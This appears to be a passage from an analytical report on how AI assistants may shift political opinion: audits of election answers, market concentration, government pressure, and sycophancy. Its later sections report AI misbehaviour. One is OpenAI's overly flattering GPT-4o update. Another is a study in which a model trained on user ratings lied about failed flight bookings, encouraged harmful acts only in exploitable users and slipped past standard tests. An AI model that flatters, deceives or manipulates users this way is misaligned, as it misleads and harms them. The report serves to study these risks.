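next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of others

edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ is how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, and m is how much of the writer's opinion survives the edit. The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour whose opinion never changes.

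Suppose everyone starts at 50 out of 100, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 80. The first edits turn 50 into 53, which moves everyone's opinion to 52.4. The next edits start from there, and opinions eventually settle at about 58.6, so an initial nudge of 3 points leads to a total shift of almost 9.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people give their original opinion half the weight (λ = 0.5), opinions settle at 52.7, and the network adds nothing to the nudge. If people are as pliable as before but only a tenth of what they read has gone through the AI, opinions settle at 51.2. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations using data from real social networks, but the people in those simulations still followed the equation, and nobody has observed the amplification on a platform.

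### Noticing the slant, and warning people about it

When a summary is accurate but slanted, readers have no factual errors to correct, and they would need a second account of the same event to see what it plays down. Most people ask for a summary to avoid reading several accounts. Writing help is even harder to judge because the result looks like the user's own opinion, in a text they approved word by word. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, most people who received biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

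In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Fisher and colleagues similarly found that participants who recognised the bias were no less affected, though those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Both findings are only correlations, since participants were not assigned to recognise the bias or to know more about AI. "Sponsored" labels on books had a similarly weak effect.

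DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a more pointed warning can work better. Their study included 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 used truthful arguments to try to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

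Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. A milder warning without the picture reduced the effect by 23%. A general statement that models have biases and that AI companies try to correct them reduced the effect significantly less than either warning.

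Either of two differences could explain why the successful warnings did better than Williams-Ceci's. They told people that the bias was against their own side, which gave them a reason to resist, and people who received the strongest warning wrote and argued more. These people were also in a conversation with an open opponent, whereas someone accepting half a sentence from a writing assistant has nobody to argue with.

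Even with the warning, the model kept about three-quarters of its persuasive effect. The warning also did harm, because the model was giving people the economists' view and those who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Among people who held the belief strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. A politician could use the same message to discredit an assistant whose answers were accurate.

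### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Several organisations tested how assistants answered voters' questions before the US elections of November 2026. The failure rates they reported ranged from zero to 90%, largely because they counted different things.

McQue reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

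*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, covered 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. When researchers asked general questions in English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have misled voters enough to affect their ability to vote. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late.

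The States United Democracy Center, which works on election administration, got a better result on basic facts when it retested ChatGPT and Google's AI in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. The error rate had fallen to zero, according to CyberScoop. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* also criticizes the assistants for sending voters to official election information less than half the time.

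The 90% figure comes from the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So most of the failing answers got their facts right and failed because an expert objected to their slant or sources. Judging answers on slant and sources is stricter and more subjective than only checking facts such as polling dates.

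OpenAI responded to such problems by connecting ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported on October 20 that the connection was live across the United States. Official data can correct a wrong deadline but can't settle how to describe a candidate.

### Advice on whom to vote for

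Some voters want AI models to help them choose a candidate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked an AI model which candidate was the closest match for him. Without such help, voters in these races often guess or pick a familiar surname.

AI voting advice can help voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI guide built on data from the non-partisan site Ballotpedia chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than voters who relied on their usual sources did. They also reported less hostility between parties and a stronger intention to vote. But such a guide can also worsen the match between voters and candidates, and voters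 would have trouble telling if it had.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that, before the 2024 US election, three models consistently gave pro-Biden responses in conversation, whatever the participant's position. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommending candidates ahead of Brazil's elections.

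In the midterm study, Grok mostly chose Republicans and GPT mostly chose Democrats, but the study had to forbid hedging to get the models to name candidates. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team at MIT is collecting broader evidence on what voters see, but its researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. This work is harder when answers vary by user, because an auditor and a voter may get different answers.

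### Partisan and state-controlled sources

When an assistant searches the web, its answer can reflect the slant of the pages it finds, as Grok's choices in the midterm races probably did. Forum AI's experts marked answers down for citing foreign state-controlled outlets, according to Anchor Change, whose author is one of those experts.

A voter who doesn't ask an assistant will probably use a search engine, so search engines are the fairer comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search results. For the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. The test was stricter for chatbots in one respect, because a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false premise, while a search engine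 failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information.

Outsiders are also trying to influence assistants' answers. The Inquirer reports that campaigns write web pages for chatbots to pick up. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned research on how voters use models to learn about candidates, using Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign as a case. A slant introduced this way is deliberate, but it reflects the campaign's aims rather than those of the assistant's owner.

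### Error, inheritance or an owner's purpose

Most of the midterm failures look like errors. Meta gains nothing when Muse Spark gives people a voting date that is a day late. Omissions are harder to classify, because a list that leaves out half the candidates probably favours the well-known ones, even if nobody intended it. Auditors could record which candidates are left out. Omissions spread evenly across parties would suggest carelessness, but even if one party's candidates were omitted more often, the cause could be thinner coverage of them on the web.

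The default slant in summaries and edited posts seems to come mostly from training data. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases in models from competing companies on different continents, and suggest that the models learned from much of the same internet text. Karell said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the summaries experiment suggests AI companies "have the ability to shape people's opinions". The experiment does suggest this, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI chose the slant of GPT-4o's default summaries. In the experiments with the largest effects, the researchers set the models' purpose themselves.

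The clearest link to an owner's decision comes from "Explain this post", a feature on X that has Grok add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it on posts about abortion, using the instructions X had published. Grok's context agreed more often with posts that opposed abortion than with posts that supported abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline from X.

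X therefore caused this slant, though its staff may not have foreseen how the guideline would affect posts about abortion. Changing a guideline is easy, and in separate tests a conservative instruction in the system prompt weakened or reversed the models' usual bias in favour of abortion when they edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues could find the responsible line only because X had released the prompt. If the prompt had been private, they would have seen the same slant but could not have told whether it came from the instructions or the training.

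## What concentration adds to the effect of single answers

A shift of two or three points in one person's opinion rarely matters to anyone else. If one company's assistant moved tens of millions of people that far in the same direction, it could decide a close election. Whether that could happen depends partly on how many companies share the audience and whether their slants cancel out.

### How concentrated the audience is

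Three companies receive more than 90% of visits to the main assistants' websites, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which compares seven assistants using estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* instead reports the share of American adults who say they ever use each assistant.

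| Assistant | Share of web visits worldwide, October 2026 | Share of US web visits, October 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 62.9% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 16.5% | 24% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 14.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 1.0% | – |
| Grok | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 1.1% | – |
| Copilot | 0.7% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Meta AI | – | – | 14% |

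Copilot has many users but few web visits, because most people reach it through Windows and other Microsoft products. Claude has far more visits than expected for its number of users, partly because its US visits more than quadrupled in the year to October. Grok had 15.2% of the app market in early 2026, according to figures from the data company Apptopia in Fortune (2026), but only 3.5% of web visits in January.

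Economists often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl index, H, the sum of the squared shares. H is 1 for a monopoly and 0.10 for ten equal companies. Momentic's figures give an H of 0.40 worldwide and 0.45 in the United States, about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal companies. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets with an H above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

Scaled to add up to 100%, Pew's figures give a lower H of 0.23, but they count someone who tried an assistant once the same as someone who uses it all day. The calculation also treats Copilot as a competitor to ChatGPT, even though Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models. If all of Copilot's answers came from those models, combining the two would raise H to 0.34.

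The market has become less concentrated. In May 2025 ChatGPT had 79% of worldwide visits, and H was about 0.64. ChatGPT has since lost share, mostly to Gemini, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. Concentration also varies by country, which matters because elections are national. Gemini narrowly leads in Italy, while ChatGPT has 68% of visits in the United Kingdom.

### When slants cancel out

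A simple model shows why H matters. Suppose each owner's assistant has some slant on a question, measured in points towards one side or the other. If owner i has a share wᵢ of the audience and a slant xᵢ, the average slant reaching the public is

average slant = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Suppose also that each slant is equally likely to favour either side, that all have the same variance, s², and that one owner's slant reveals nothing about another's. Variances of independent quantities add up, and each share enters squared, so

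variance of the average slant = s²(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …) = s²H

If the slants have a correlation r, every pair of owners adds something too. The products of different owners' shares add up to 1 − H, so the variance becomes s²H + rs²(1 − H), or

variance of the average slant = s²(r + (1 − r)H)

For example, four owners might have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which gives H = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. The table compares them with ten owners with equal shares when s, the typical size of one owner's slant, is 10 points. The typical size of the average slant is the square root of its variance.

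| | Four unequal owners | Ten equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Typical average slant if r = 0 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Typical average slant if r = 0.5 | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |

If the owners' slants are independent, the more competitive market halves the average slant. If their correlation is 0.5, it removes only about an eighth, because competition doesn't dilute the slant that owners share. Even a thousand equal owners would then leave a typical slant of about 7.1 points.

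This is an illustration, because nobody has measured s or r for real owners, and both must vary by subject. Competition should dilute a bias toward Google's phones, since only Google has a stake in whether people buy them, but every AI company has a stake in who pays when an assistant gives harmful advice. Most assistants are also likely to share any slant inherited from similar training text. The model omits any average lean across assistants. If every assistant leaned five points to the left, the public would get the full five-point lean however many owners there were.

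Opposite slants don't necessarily cancel out either. GPT and Grok favoured opposite parties in the study of midterm races, but ChatGPT gets about 24 times as many US web visits as Grok. If people asked each for voting advice in proportion to those visits, Grok's picks would offset only about 4% of ChatGPT's.

The average also doesn't show how much slant each person gets. Someone who uses only one assistant gets its full slant, however many competitors it has.

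### A rough estimate for one election

Suppose OpenAI had ordered ChatGPT to favour one party before the US midterms of November 2026. There is no evidence that it did, but the number of votes at stake would have been roughly

votes changed = voters × share who ask × owner's share × persuasion effect × fraction that lasts

About 124.3 million people voted, according to a preliminary University of Florida estimate published by the League of Women Voters. Survey estimates of how many people ask assistants about elections differ. A Pew survey in mid-October put the figure at 8% of adults (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). AP-NORC's figure was 21%, which includes people who only planned to ask (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

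The low case puts OpenAI's share at 38%, ChatGPT's share of all the uses people reported to Pew, and the high case puts it at 63%, ChatGPT's share of US web visits. For the persuasion effect, the low case uses the change of 1 percentage point that Velez and colleagues estimated for their covert campaign on basic income. The high case uses results from Canada and Poland, where about one person in ten reported a different voting intention after an openly persuasive conversation. The low case assumes that a third of the effect remains on election day, as it did a month after the US election experiment. The high case assumes that people ask so close to the election that all of it remains.

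| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 124.3 million | 124.3 million |
| Share who ask an assistant about the election | 8% | 21% |
| ChatGPT's share | 38% | 63% |
| Votes changed among the people it reaches | 1% | 10% |
| Fraction that lasts until election day | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Votes changed** | **about 13,000** | **about 1.6 million** |

The low case is about 30 votes in each of the 435 House districts, which would almost never change the result. The high case is about 3,800 votes per district, or 1.3% of the total. If all of those voters switched from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by 2.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race.

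The high case is close to an upper limit for these inputs, because it assumes that ChatGPT openly argues for one party with everyone who asks. In the US presidential experiment, only one person in 25 reported a different voting intention, and using that rate would reduce the total to about 660,000 votes. An owner with a smaller audience would have much less influence. The high case falls to about 68,000 votes using Grok's 2.6% share of web visits, or about 400,000 using its share of the app market.

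### Why the total may be far smaller

Many of the questions people choose to ask leave little room for persuasion. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims and 40% looked up practical matters such as polling places. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Counting only those people reduces the low case to about 5,000 votes. Using AP-NORC's equivalent figure, 10% of adults, roughly halves the high case. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who did ask for this kind of help, but they are a much smaller group than users as a whole.

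People who ask chatbots about elections may also be hard to persuade or less likely to vote. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, describes a survey in which 9% of undecided voters said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, who vote at higher rates. The share of voters who ask chatbots about elections is therefore probably lower than the share of all adults who do.

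Voters also hear from friends, campaigns and the news, and many use more than one assistant. Going by Pew's figures, the average chatbot user has tried more than two. Someone who asks both ChatGPT and Gemini about a candidate may notice that their answers differ. The answers themselves may be little help in deciding which is right, since Similarweb found that ChatGPT cited sources in response to only about 6.8% of US prompts in May 2026.

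Users can also switch assistants, although the market figures are limited evidence that they do. ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits fell from 73% to 57% in the year to October 2026, but its number of visits fell by only 2%, so its rivals grew mostly without taking visits from it. The figures also provide no evidence that political slant influenced anyone's choice.

However, the estimate counts only people who ask a chatbot. Pew Research Center found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, compared with about half who use chatbots. Someone who searches for a candidate's name can read a slanted summary without having decided to consult AI. Google, which writes many of these summaries, may therefore reach more voters than Gemini's share suggests.

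### Pressure on a few companies

Concentration also makes assistants easier for governments to influence. In Besley and Prat's model, capturing the media costs a government more when there are more outlets. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together receive 94% of US web visits to the main assistants. A government that influenced those three companies would reach most of the audience, and each company could apply a change to all its users at once.

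In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these rules, the contract must let the agency charge the vendor for removing the model. Vendors can show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and test results, without handing over the model itself.

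That disclosure could help outside researchers find the cause of a slant, as X's published instructions for Grok did. The greater risk comes from how officials define neutrality. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that the order's examples of ideological bias include unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor might respond by making its model avoid these subjects, even when a user asks what researchers have found.

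The order covers only what the government buys, so a company could legally keep a different model for the public. But maintaining two models costs money, and a company hoping for contracts or favourable regulation may not want to offer the public a model that officials dislike. Brookings also lists gestures by technology companies towards the Trump administration, including Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" and Amazon's $40 million licence fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. These show a willingness to please the government, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a model.

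Conservative groups put pressure on the companies too. The Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it regards as liberal media bias, argues that assistants rely too heavily on left-wing sources. Fox News reported that when asked about the latest developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mostly left out a recent Fox report about offensive posts on his old Reddit account. Gemini listed four favourable developments before mentioning "scrutiny" of his online past. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate.

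The complaint is reasonable, because a voter would probably want to know about the posts. But it concerns one question about one candidate, asked soon after the report appeared. ChatGPT mentioned that Platner's old posts had become a campaign issue, and Claude mentioned an earlier controversy about them. To show a partisan pattern, researchers would need to ask the same question about many candidates with comparable scandals from both parties.

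Another of the Media Research Center's examples looks more like an error. In January, ChatGPT denied that the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. A model whose training data ended before Kirk's death in September 2025 could easily give that answer if it didn't search the web, even if it had no political bias.

China's content rules are more direct, since they apply to every public assistant. Competition between assistants gives users little protection when the same government constrains them all. In the simple model, the rules push r towards 1 on subjects the government cares about. They can also affect people outside China. In September 2026, DeepSeek's share of visits to the seven assistants was about 1% in the United Kingdom but 32% in Russia.

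### Did American assistants move right?

If pressure from Washington had changed the main assistants, their answers to political questions should have become more conservative. Brookings tested this in autumn 2025 on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama, and on two assistants from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search.

The researchers used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 questions about economic and social issues, and a 16-question quiz from Pew that places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each assistant each question in a new chat, collected three answers and kept the most common one. If an assistant refused, they told it up to five times to choose one of the options. They then compared the answers with those David Rozado had collected in 2024 using the same wording.

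The mainstream assistants still leaned left when they answered, and Brookings found no evidence of a meaningful move to the right, except in Grok. Grok moved clearly right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". These mixed results fit those of the New York Times test.

The result is some evidence that owners had not quietly changed their models to please the administration, but the test took place only a few months after the order. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than its predecessor, so the quizzes couldn't show whether either model's political leaning had changed. Anthropic may have added safeguards because of political pressure, or to stop its model from expressing opinions. Brookings also acknowledges that quizzes oversimplify political beliefs and don't capture long conversations.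 An owner could change how its assistant describes the president without changing its answer to a question about globalisation.

The two conservative assistants show how hard it can be to give an assistant a different slant. Arya answered almost every question conservatively and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other assistant rated both parties 50 or declined. But Arya gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions and sometimes jumbled its words. Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet its answers were left of centre on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity's answer engine, and changing the sources apparently did little to change the answers. So a new brand doesn't necessarily add an independent viewpoint to the market.

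### Owners' political spending

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on politics. During the 2026 campaign, the political group Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $140 million. Another group, Public First Action, had $50 million available, including $20 million from Anthropic. The two groups take different sides on AI regulation, so the owners' political aims differ even on a subject that affects them all.

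Critics sometimes treat such ties as evidence of slanted answers. Fox News reports that media watchdogs have pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic executives' links with the Democratic Party and to Musk's alliance with Trump. Spending shows what an owner wants, and so which subjects to test, but it doesn't show what the owner has done to a model. Koch and Posztos, for example, found no sign that Musk's spending affected Grokipedia's biographies.

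An owner who wants to influence an election can also buy advertising, which is legal and predictable. Slanting an assistant might cost less, but it would risk a scandal and, judging by the covert experiment, might achieve little. An owner who does both is a greater concern, because voters could see the owner's advertisements for a candidate and then ask the owner's assistant whether the claims in them are true.

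### Open-weight models as a counterweight

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers or choose among companies that host it. The original developer can't change a downloaded copy, add a hidden system prompt to it or withdraw it to satisfy a government. Researchers can also test the same copy repeatedly, whereas a commercial assistant may change between tests.

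Open-weight models also make it easier to start a competitor. A newspaper, university or political party can adapt an existing model for much less than it would cost to train a new one, and publish the instructions it gives the model. Even the possibility of such competitors may restrain the large owners, because a business that objects to a model's slant could switch to another.

The restraint is weaker for ordinary users. Most people want an app that works immediately, remembers their conversations and searches the web, and few would install a model themselves to avoid a slight political slant. If another company runs the model for them, that company controls the system prompt, search sources and filters, so the same concerns apply to it. Web-visit figures don't measure how many people use downloaded models.

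Downloading a model doesn't remove what it learned in training. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a copy running in another country can still refuse the same questions and give the same account of China's government. Retraining can change this, but whoever retrains the model has to know what to look for and may add a slant of their own.

Open-weight models can make a market look more diverse than it is. Suppose twenty companies each have 5% of the audience, but all run the same open-weight model with few changes. H would be 0.05 if calculated by company and 1 if calculated by model. Users could switch apps and still get the same slant from the shared model.

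## Engagement and flattery in assistants and in social media feeds

Concentrated ownership matters most when an owner's slant pushes every user the same way. Assistants also tend to agree with whoever is asking, even when that makes their answers less accurate. This bias, which researchers call sycophancy, changes with the user. It is similar to the divisive posts in social media feeds in that both involve a company adjusting its product to how users respond. But assistant and social media companies make money differently, and people disagree about how much that will protect assistants.

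### How feeds rank posts

Facebook began sorting its feed by engagement in 2009, and Twitter and YouTube later did much the same, according to Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. Engagement is anything measurable that a user does with a post, such as liking it or replying to it. When someone opens the app, a model predicts how likely that person is to do each of these things with each available post. The app then ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

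score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post about a school budget and a 0.5% chance of replying. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the post a score of about 0.12. An insult aimed at the other party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, would score about 0.43 and rank higher, even though the user is less likely to like it. An audit by Milli and colleagues, quoted in Asia Times, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed.

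Advertising gives the company a reason to rank posts this way. If a feed shows one advertisement a minute and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, an extra minute a day from a billion users brings in $5 million a day. The company can test two rankings on different users and keep the one that leads them to spend more time on the feed, which can favor angry posts without anyone at the company intending it.

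### How training on approval rewards agreement

A social media feed selects posts that other people wrote, while an assistant writes its own answers. The assistant's owner can move those answers towards what users like by including users' approval among the reward signals used in post-training, alongside others such as correctness and safety.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer might score 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66, but if approval counts for more than about 43%, the flattering answer wins. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people comparing answers can favour ones that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful.

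In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT too flattering, at a time when it had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days after the release, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

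The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response, a mistake that would be familiar to anyone who has worked on a social media feed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

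Outsiders can't check how much each change contributed, and OpenAI described its own assessment as early. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. It reversed the update within days because the flattery was so obvious, but a smaller increase in flattery might have passed the same checks and stayed in the model.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

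In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a company trained a model mainly on users' ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models.

The trained model learned to do whatever earned approval. It came to agree strongly with even the most extreme political views of simulated users. It learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted an error. It also encouraged users to take drugs or commit theft when they wanted support for doing so and rewarded the model for giving it.

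Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-style conversations easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Nobody designed this behaviour, but it is a version of the hidden conditional loyalty discussed earlier.

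Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change, and the obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores. When another model screened out the worst conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about flights but learned to talk users out of booking them.

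The experiment used only simulated users, who were often much easier to please than real people. OpenAI also uses several reward signals, not just ratings. The experiment is better evidence that such problems can go undetected, because it shows that a company could see nothing wrong in its average test scores while its model treated a small group of users badly.

### What flattering advice does to people

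Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter users and how the flattery affects them. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases in which the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

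The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their actions. On scales from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In related experiments, people imagined a conflict, read a sycophantic or disapproving answer, and wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who read a sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a disapproving one.

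Because the other model disapproved, these differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several views without taking sides. It found that the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

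The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary assistant, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

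The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. But it still narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% of them predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

The remaining 38% of the arguments, and the facts that came with them, apparently outweighed the flattery. Participants may also have expected flattery and allowed for it, much as the customer in Crawford and Sobel's model allows for a seller's known bias. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. Flattery still had an effect, though. With the more flattering assistant, 77% of the arguments supported the user and almost all of the narrowing disappeared.

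The two sets of results are compatible. A question about a tax bill has a correct answer, which an assistant can give while being agreeable. When someone asks whether they treated their sister badly, the assistant has only one side of the story and few facts to add, so its agreement may be most of what the user gets from the reply.

### Do users want more flattery?

Naveed and Fain tested whether people like an accurate assistant. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different system prompts and measured how it behaved on standard tests.

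| Instruction in the system prompt | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions of the assistant, and another 198 each use one for feedback on emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the one without instructions, but each study had about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

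Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want extra flattery either. They found the more flattering assistant slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer the flattering model, but the alternative told them they were wrong. Together, the three studies suggest that approval falls when an assistant becomes more candid than today's products and barely changes when it becomes more flattering. A company that follows its users' ratings would then have little reason to increase flattery and some reason not to reduce it.

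Models on the market fit this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The models' average sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

### The dispute over business models

Brady and Finkel, who study political division, expect advertising to make assistants worse, even if no advertiser changes an answer. They argue that a company that needs users' attention will gradually make design choices that keep people in the app, and that a model that already tends to agree will end up validating users' political grievances. Facebook also said that its feed simply showed people what was relevant to them.

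Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) presents the opposite case, drawing on the philosopher Dan Williams and the writer Dylan Matthews. A social network loses no money by carrying a conspiracy theory, which may hold people's attention, but a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. If companies need accurate models for their business customers, everyone else may get accurate answers too. Williams has called his thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya.

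This argument is weakest when extended from business customers to everyone else. Vox suggests that making a model biased for consumers is hard without damaging it for businesses. But the business version of Grok gave much more neutral answers than the same model did with xAI's instructions, and Naveed and Fain used only a system prompt to make an assistant abandon most of its correct answers. An owner can therefore sell law firms an accurate assistant while selling everyone else one that tends to agree with them. Vox accepts that a company struggling to win business customers might do this.

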